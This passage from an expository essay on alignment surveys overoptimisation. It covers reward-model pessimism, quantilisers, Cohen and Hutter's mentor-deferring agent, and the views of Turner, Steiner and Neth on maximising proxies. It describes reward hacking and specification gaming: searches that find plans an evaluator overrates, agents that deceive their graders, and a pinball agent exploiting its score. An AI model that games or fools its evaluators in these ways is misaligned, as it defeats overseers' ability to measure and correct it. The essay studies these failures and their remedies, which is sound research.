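The right degree of pessimism depends on V. Suppose a new plan has U = 1.0 and an unfamiliarity of 1, and a familiar plan has U = 0.6 and an unfamiliarity of 0.1. If the agent maximises U minus λ times the unfamiliarity, it switches to the familiar plan once λ exceeds 0.44. Switching is right if the new plan's V is 0.2 and wrong if it is 0.9, but U and the detector's output are the same in both cases.

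The theorems don't help with choosing how much caution to apply. The theorem for designs requires a "sufficiently large" α, and the one for caution requires a λ that depends on how wrong the reward model is in unfamiliar directions. In practice, the researchers relied on fixed settings or on true answers. Trabucco and colleagues used one value of τ for all continuous problems and another for all discrete ones. They report that larger values made the search more stable. This is puzzling, because a larger τ allows higher scores at the endpoints and so should mean less caution.

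Yu and colleagues varied the weight on the penalty from 0 (reward model only) to 1 (penalty only). At n = 512, accuracy on GSM8K was 71.2% with a weight of 0, 76.0% with 0.4, 81.0% with 0.8 and 79.8% with 1. A wide range of weights worked well on GSM8K, but finding that range required knowing the correct answers, and on the harder tests a weight of 1 was best. Engineers without correct answers could have people label a sample of optimised outputs and check whether U_low exceeds the labels. However, they would then lose the main advantage of these methods, which is that they need no new labels.

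### Searching for flaws in the detector

A learned penalty also has errors, and a search for high U minus the penalty favours options whose penalty is too small. Suppose 1% of a policy's responses are bad but score very highly, and the penalty misses one in a thousand of these. Best-of-512 then has about a 0.5% chance of drawing a bad response that the penalty misses, and with 100,000 draws the chance rises to 63%. The experiments on caution stopped at 512 draws, so they provide little evidence about stronger searches.

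The penalty in those experiments also depends on the reward model's own features, so it misses strange texts to which the model assigns ordinary features, as a Bayesian last layer does.

Conservative objective models and PET are better protected, because each round of training includes a search against the current model and corrects what the search finds. But each method trains against only one kind of search, 50 gradient steps for conservative objective models and 64 draws for PET. PET's reward model also withstood reinforcement learning, a much stronger search, though nobody trained a new attacker against the finished model. Such attackers have beaten Go programs that had learned to resist earlier attackers.

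Other overrated options are familiar. For example, the robot policy sometimes opened the wrong drawer before training, so a detector trained on its behaviour would probably classify that as normal. And if labellers overrate a common kind of answer, a careful lower bound on their judgement can still be higher than V.

### An agent that defers to a mentor

Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter extended the minimum rule for ensembles to models of the whole world in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). Their idealised Bayesian agent considers a large collection of world models, each of which predicts what the agent will observe and how much reward it will receive, and updates their probabilities as evidence arrives. It selects models in order of probability, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability reaches a level β. It then chooses the policy with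 the highest worst-case expected reward across these models.

Suppose three models have probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. A new action is worth 1 under the first two and 0 under the third, and a familiar action is worth 0.6 under all three. An agent that averaged over the models would value the new action at 0.99 and take it. With β = 0.95, the pessimistic agent keeps only the first two models and also takes the new action. With β = 0.995, it keeps all three and chooses the familiar action.

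Left alone, such an agent might never try anything new, and so never learn that the third model was wrong. Cohen and Hutter therefore let it hand control at some steps to a mentor, either a person or a policy already known to be safe, and learn from what happens. They prove that the agent's performance eventually becomes at least as good as the mentor's, while the probability of deferring falls to zero.

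They also prove that, with β high enough, the agent is very unlikely to cause an event that has never happened before. The designers don't have to list the events they fear. The proof relies on the collection including models that match all past experience but predict no reward after the new event. Past experience can't refute such a model, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent still takes it into account and avoids the event. If the mentor causes the event first, the agent gets evidence about what follows.

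This protects against unprecedented disasters but has a serious drawback, because it also blocks unprecedented successes. The agent is guaranteed to perform at least as well as the mentor, but not as well as possible. The guarantee also requires a mentor who is available whenever the agent defers. Nobody could run the agent as defined, because it would have to compare policies across an enormous collection of world models.

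## Whether an agent should maximise a value model at all

Ensembles, new labels and pessimistic training are all attempts to build a value model that an agent can safely maximise. Some researchers think this is the wrong aim. Jessica Taylor would limit how strongly an agent selects for high scores. Alex Turner argues that an agent can act on its values without searching for the plan that scores highest. Charlie Steiner doubts that people have a single true utility function for a model to match.

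### Quantilisers

Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantiliser in 2015. Besides U, it needs a trusted distribution γ over actions, such as the probability that a person would take each one. The agent ranks the actions by U, keeps the highest-ranked ones that together make up a fraction q of γ's probability, and picks one of them at random. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes the result as a compromise between a human and a maximiser. With q = 1 the agent imitates γ, and as q approaches zero it picks the highest-scoring action that γ ever produces.

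Cutting γ down to a fraction q and rescaling it multiplies the probability of any action by at most 1/q. If Q is the quantiliser's distribution and c(a) is the harm that action a does, which can be zero but not negative, then

expected harm = Σ Q(a) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ γ(a) · c(a)

With q = 0.01, expected harm is at most 100 times what it would be under γ. Suppose γ assigns a disastrous action a probability of 1 in 10,000, and U gives that action the highest score. A maximiser always takes it, while a 0.01-quantiliser takes it 1% of the time. The bound holds even if the designers don't know which action is harmful or why.

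A q-quantiliser caps the coverage ratio at 1/q. Best-of-100 has the same cap as a 0.01-quantiliser, but the quantiliser gives the highest-scoring actions as much probability as the cap allows, so no other policy under that cap has a higher expected U. On average, best-of-100 picks an option at about the 99.0th percentile of U, and the 0.01-quantiliser picks one at about the 99.5th.

The table applies quantilisers to Gans's three outputs, with the language model as γ.

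| q | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of C | Expected U | Expected V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| 0.05 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.40 |

A moderate q gives a higher expected V here than best-of-n does with any number of draws. Under best-of-n, expected V never rose much above 0.84. But an engineer who sees only U would keep lowering q. *Embedded Agency* (2019) makes this criticism, describing the setting as a knob that seems to improve performance while it increases risk, until the system fails, possibly without warning.

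Hard problems require a small q. If only one action in a billion under γ would solve a problem, the agent needs a q of about one in a billion to find it reliably, and the guarantee then allows up to a billion times γ's expected harm. The guarantee also depends on how safe γ is. If people cause serious harm in 1% of cases, a guarantee that allows a hundredfold increase gives no protection. *Embedded Agency* raises the questions of where a trusted distribution would come from and how anyone would estimate its expected harm.

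Repeated decisions weaken the guarantee further. Suppose a trading program buys or sells one share every minute, and people do each half the time. With q = 0.5, the program always takes whichever action has the higher U. Any particular sequence of 20 trades has a probability of about one in a million under γ, but the program can produce it with certainty. Total expected harm is still at most doubled if the harm from each trade adds up, but it could be a million times as large if one particular sequence would crash the market.

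A quantiliser might also hand its work to a maximiser. *Embedded Agency* objects that a quantiliser has no special reason to preserve its own method when it improves itself or builds other agents. MIRI argues that a quantiliser will avoid such delegation if it is rare under the base distribution γ. Whether this holds depends on how rare it is and how strongly the quantiliser optimises. If people build maximisers in one case out of a thousand and the utility function U favours doing so, a 0.01-quantiliser may do it in one case out of ten.

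### When the guarantee applies

Taylor's guarantee limits harm, but an action can also have benefits that U misses. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, works out what this implies for true utility. Suppose U overrates actions by at most k on average under γ, and never underrates any action by more than b. Then

expected V ≥ expected U − k/q − b · (1 − q)/q

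If U never underrates anything, b is zero and the last term disappears. Otherwise that term can be large. For example, when k = 0, b = 1 and q = 0.01, 99% of actions can be worth 1 more than their scores and the top 1% can be worth 99 less than theirs, with an average error of zero.

Carey proves that if there is no limit in either direction, only imitating γ has any guarantee. This case may be realistic, because everyday actions can have very large good and bad effects in the distant future. These effects cancel out on average, but a quantiliser could keep the bad ones while losing the good ones.

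Carey also tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks. In each, an agent trained to maximise the proxy scored well on it and badly on the true measure. A hopping robot rewarded for leaning forward fell over, and a pinball program trapped the ball between two bumpers to collect points indefinitely. Quantilisers did better than these maximisers on all three tasks, but they clearly beat plain imitation of the human demonstrations only on the hopping task, with q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two.

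One of those two was pinball, the only task for which the theory gave a guarantee. Each quantiliser was a network trained on the best-scoring demonstrations, so it only approximated an ideal quantiliser. The top 1% of the 380 pinball games is about four games, which is very little training data.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* gives more general support for limited optimisation. In its model, a sufficiently capable maximiser of a proxy causes a catastrophe unless designers specify the proxy in astronomical detail. Under a mild condition, some weaker level of optimisation of the same proxy improves on present performance, but the result doesn't show designers how to find that level. Because finding it is difficult, Maier and colleagues conclude that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimisation. A quantiliser supplies such a limit only if designers can estimate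 the harm under γ. The LessWrong entry *Quantilization* describes the quantiliser as more of a theoretical tool than a design anyone could build.

### Acting on values without maximising a score

Turner accepts that no learned evaluator is likely to survive an unlimited search for high ratings. He denies that a capable agent has to carry out such a search. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. An agent that looks for the plan its evaluator rates highest will, if it searches widely enough, find plans that the evaluator overrates.
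2. A value is an influence on decisions in certain situations, and doesn't have to assign a rating to every possible plan.
3. Values guide which plans an agent thinks of and which it accepts. The agent isn't looking for whatever would make those values respond most strongly.
4. An agent that can predict where its own thinking will lead avoids looking for plans that would fool it, because being fooled would get it less of what it values.
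5. Its values therefore need to work only in the situations it actually gets into.

Turner illustrates the second premise with someone who values candy. That value consists of thousands of small dispositions, such as reaching for candy when it is in view. Someone who lost one of them, such as salivating at the word "candy", would still value candy. Two people can also both value candy while differing in many of these dispositions.

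His other example is a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. She could make him care about working hard, or about doing things that she would judge to be hard work. In the first case, he has no reason to deceive her. In the second, her judgement has to be right about every plan he could think of, including plans to deceive her. In a later essay, *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem*, Turner calls robust grading "unnecessary, extremely hard, and unnatural".

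Critics reply that a capable agent still has to compare plans. In Turner's own sketch of an agent that values diamonds, the agent starts with an empty plan, generates five changes at a time, accepts the first that increases the predicted number of diamonds, and repeats until it finds no more improvements. This process searches for high predictions, so it favours plans whose results the agent overestimates.

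Turner answers that the source of the proposals matters. An agent rewarded in training for making diamonds will mostly think of ways to make diamonds, while one rewarded for high ratings will also think of ways to fool the evaluator. But he has acknowledged that he has no precise definition separating the two kinds of agent.

If one proposal in a million would fool the agent, a set of 100 proposals has a 0.01% chance of including such a plan, while a set of ten million almost certainly includes one. Turner's argument is convincing for a person choosing between three research projects, who will occasionally choose badly but seldom disastrously. For a machine that considers millions of plans, the argument holds only if the share of misleading proposals stays extremely small. Premise 4 is meant to ensure this, but the agent can also be wrong when it predicts whether a plan would fool it.

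The critics also point out that training can instil the wrong value. Suppose someone rewards the diamond agent for making pretty, transparent stones, which at first are always diamonds. The agent might later fill the universe with quartz, without deceiving an evaluator. Losing one disposition out of thousands, as in the candy example, is a much milder error.

### Wentworth's demand

The alignment researcher John Wentworth wants what he calls the True Name of human values, a mathematical formulation that keeps working when a system optimises it hard. The rules of chess provide something like this for winning, because no amount of searching will lead a program to a position that meets the definition of checkmate without being checkmate.

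Turner doubts that a human brain contains any such formulation. He likes candy, but he expects that a search for whatever most strongly activates the part of his brain that makes him pursue it would find some strange stimulus, not a future full of candy. He takes this to show that values are the wrong kind of thing to maximise, not that he lacks them.

That answer may work for a finished agent, but it doesn't cover training. The language models in Gao's experiments didn't search for highly rated responses as they wrote. Reinforcement learning had already made such responses more likely, and the gold scores still fell. Turner limits his claim to how an agent makes decisions and leaves open whether engineers should use an evaluator to train it. If they do, that evaluator has to withstand optimisation during training, even if the trained agent never maximises anything. Wentworth's demand therefore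 still applies to reward models, though they need to be reliable only for the outputs that training can reach.

### People without a true utility function

The guarantees for pessimistic models and the usual definition of overoptimisation both refer to a true utility V. Steiner argues in *Goodhart: Endgame* that people have no such function. People are physical systems, and anyone who attributes preferences to them has to choose a model that separates what they want from the mistakes they make. Two models can both predict that someone on a diet will eat a slice of cake, one by treating them as wanting the cake and the other by treating them as wanting to lose weight but giving in to temptation.

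*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) cites a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that behaviour alone can't reveal the preferences of an irrational agent. Steiner makes the stronger claim that several models could remain acceptable even if we knew the exact state of a person's brain. The proof doesn't establish this, since it leaves open whether facts about the brain would single out one model.

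If Steiner is right, there is no V to subtract from U, and a learned value model can only be compared with other acceptable models of the same people. He uses "Absolute Goodhart" for the usual picture, in which values are a tiny target and missing it is a disaster, and "Relative Goodhart" for his own. An AI then behaves badly if it does any of the following:

- It models people in a way that they would object to.
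- It settles disagreements between acceptable models in a way that people dislike.
- It pushes the world into a state where it no longer makes sense to describe people as having preferences.

Suppose two acceptable models rate a familiar plan at 0.7 and 0.75, and a very strange one at 0.9 and 0.1. In an ensemble of reward models, such a wide disagreement over the strange plan would mean that at least one model was wrong, and collecting more labels could identify which. On Steiner's view, there may be no fact about which model is right. An agent that chose the strange plan because its U happened to resemble the first model would be overoptimising, unless people had some preference about how to settle such conflicts. If every acceptable model gave the strange plan a low rating, U would be wrong, as in ordinary cases of Goodhart's law.

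Most well-known cases are of that ordinary kind. Steiner mentions trainers who reward dolphins for each piece of litter they bring and find that the dolphins tear litter into smaller pieces. Any sensible model of the trainers implies that they want a clean pool. The trainers can inspect the whole pool before giving the reward, which takes more work but makes cheating harder.

Some of the earlier guarantees also hold without a single V. Taylor's inequality holds for any harm function, so it holds for all the acceptable models at once. As measured by each model, a 0.01-quantiliser does at most 100 times the harm γ would. Steiner thinks such methods help keep the world in familiar states but do little about bad outcomes within those states. He adds that their few adjustable settings can't express much about how people want to be understood.

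The hardest objection to Steiner is that his standard is circular. To find out how people want to be modelled, an AI has to model them, and different models may give different answers to that question too. Steiner accepts the circularity and says the AI's way of reasoning about us needs no deep justification. This seems tolerable where the acceptable models largely agree, but in strange cases people's views about how to model them may be as unclear as their other preferences. Steiner lists eliciting these views, and turning them into changes in how an AI learns, as unsolved problems.

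A commenter raised the more practical difficulty that sometimes every available option is unfamiliar, because the future differs from the past, especially if people want AI to invent new technologies. In those cases, Steiner would trust an AI that reasons about the options as a careful person would, but someone would again have to build that AI.

### When maximising a proxy does harm

Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, asks how much someone has to assume about true utility to show that maximising a proxy is harmful. He starts from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result that maximising a proxy, if the process settles, drives every feature of the world that the proxy ignores to its lowest value. Whether this is bad depends on a further condition, and Neth compares three:

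- Compactness: Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own condition, that the states which the resources allow at or above any given level of true utility form a closed and bounded set. It disregards the features' lowest values.
- Minimal Balance: in every feasible state where true utility is highest, at least one ignored feature is above its lowest value.
- Actual Balance: some ignored feature is above its lowest value in the starting state, and every feasible state where that feature is at its lowest value is worse than the starting state.

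His example has two features, happiness x and beauty y, and true utility is x + y. Neither feature can be negative, and 2^x + 2^y cannot exceed 20. The best state has about 3.32 of each, for a utility of 6.64. An agent that maximises happiness alone ends with x = 4.25 and y = 0, for a utility of 4.25. This is a loss if the world started with 3 of each, for a utility of 6, but a gain if it started with 2 of each, for a utility of 4.

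Compactness and Minimal Balance hold from either starting point, so neither implies that the agent makes things worse than they were. Actual Balance holds only from the first starting point. Neth also objects that Compactness fails for any utility function with a lower limit, even though maximising a proxy can still do harm in those cases.

Minimal Balance guarantees that the final state isn't the best one. Actual Balance guarantees that the final state is worse than the starting state, but it is stricter than necessary. In the earlier website example, true utility fell from 16 to 14.1 when the agent reduced both diversity and well-being to zero. The example doesn't satisfy Actual Balance, because a site with no well-being but equal amounts of the other three features would have a utility of 17.3. It would be enough to require that every feasible state with all the ignored features at their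 lowest values is worse than the starting state.

Neth's conditions are useful to someone who accepts Steiner's argument, because they assume little about utility. Minimal Balance depends only on which states are best, and Actual Balance only on which states are better than others. If Actual Balance holds under every acceptable model of what people value, maximising the proxy ends badly under all of them.

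Neth acknowledges two limits to these results. They concern the final state and do not show how soon things get worse. They also apply only to proxies that ignore some features completely, as does Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem.

### Consequences for decision theory

Neth argues that anyone who wants to apply decision theory faces a dilemma, because the true utility function is usually too complicated to write down and maximising a simpler one is eventually harmful. The dilemma remains even though, by well-known theorems, anyone whose preferences obey certain axioms acts as if maximising some utility function. The axioms don't restrict what that function values, so an AI could obey them all and still kill everyone.

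Neth concludes that decision procedures based on maximising good consequences, including cost–benefit analysis and the methods of effective altruism, are often self-defeating in the long run. The theorem supports this only when someone maximises a fixed proxy over every feasible option. A government that uses cost–benefit analysis to choose between four road schemes is far from doing that, and he agrees that proxies can improve matters in the short run.

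His preferred remedy, which he calls chill optimisation, is to maximise the best available proxy until true utility starts to fall, then stop and look for a better proxy. People using this method don't need to measure true utility, but they must notice whether things are getting better or worse. That can be difficult if the effects take years to appear or if something else caused the change. With an AI system, they also need to be able to switch it off.
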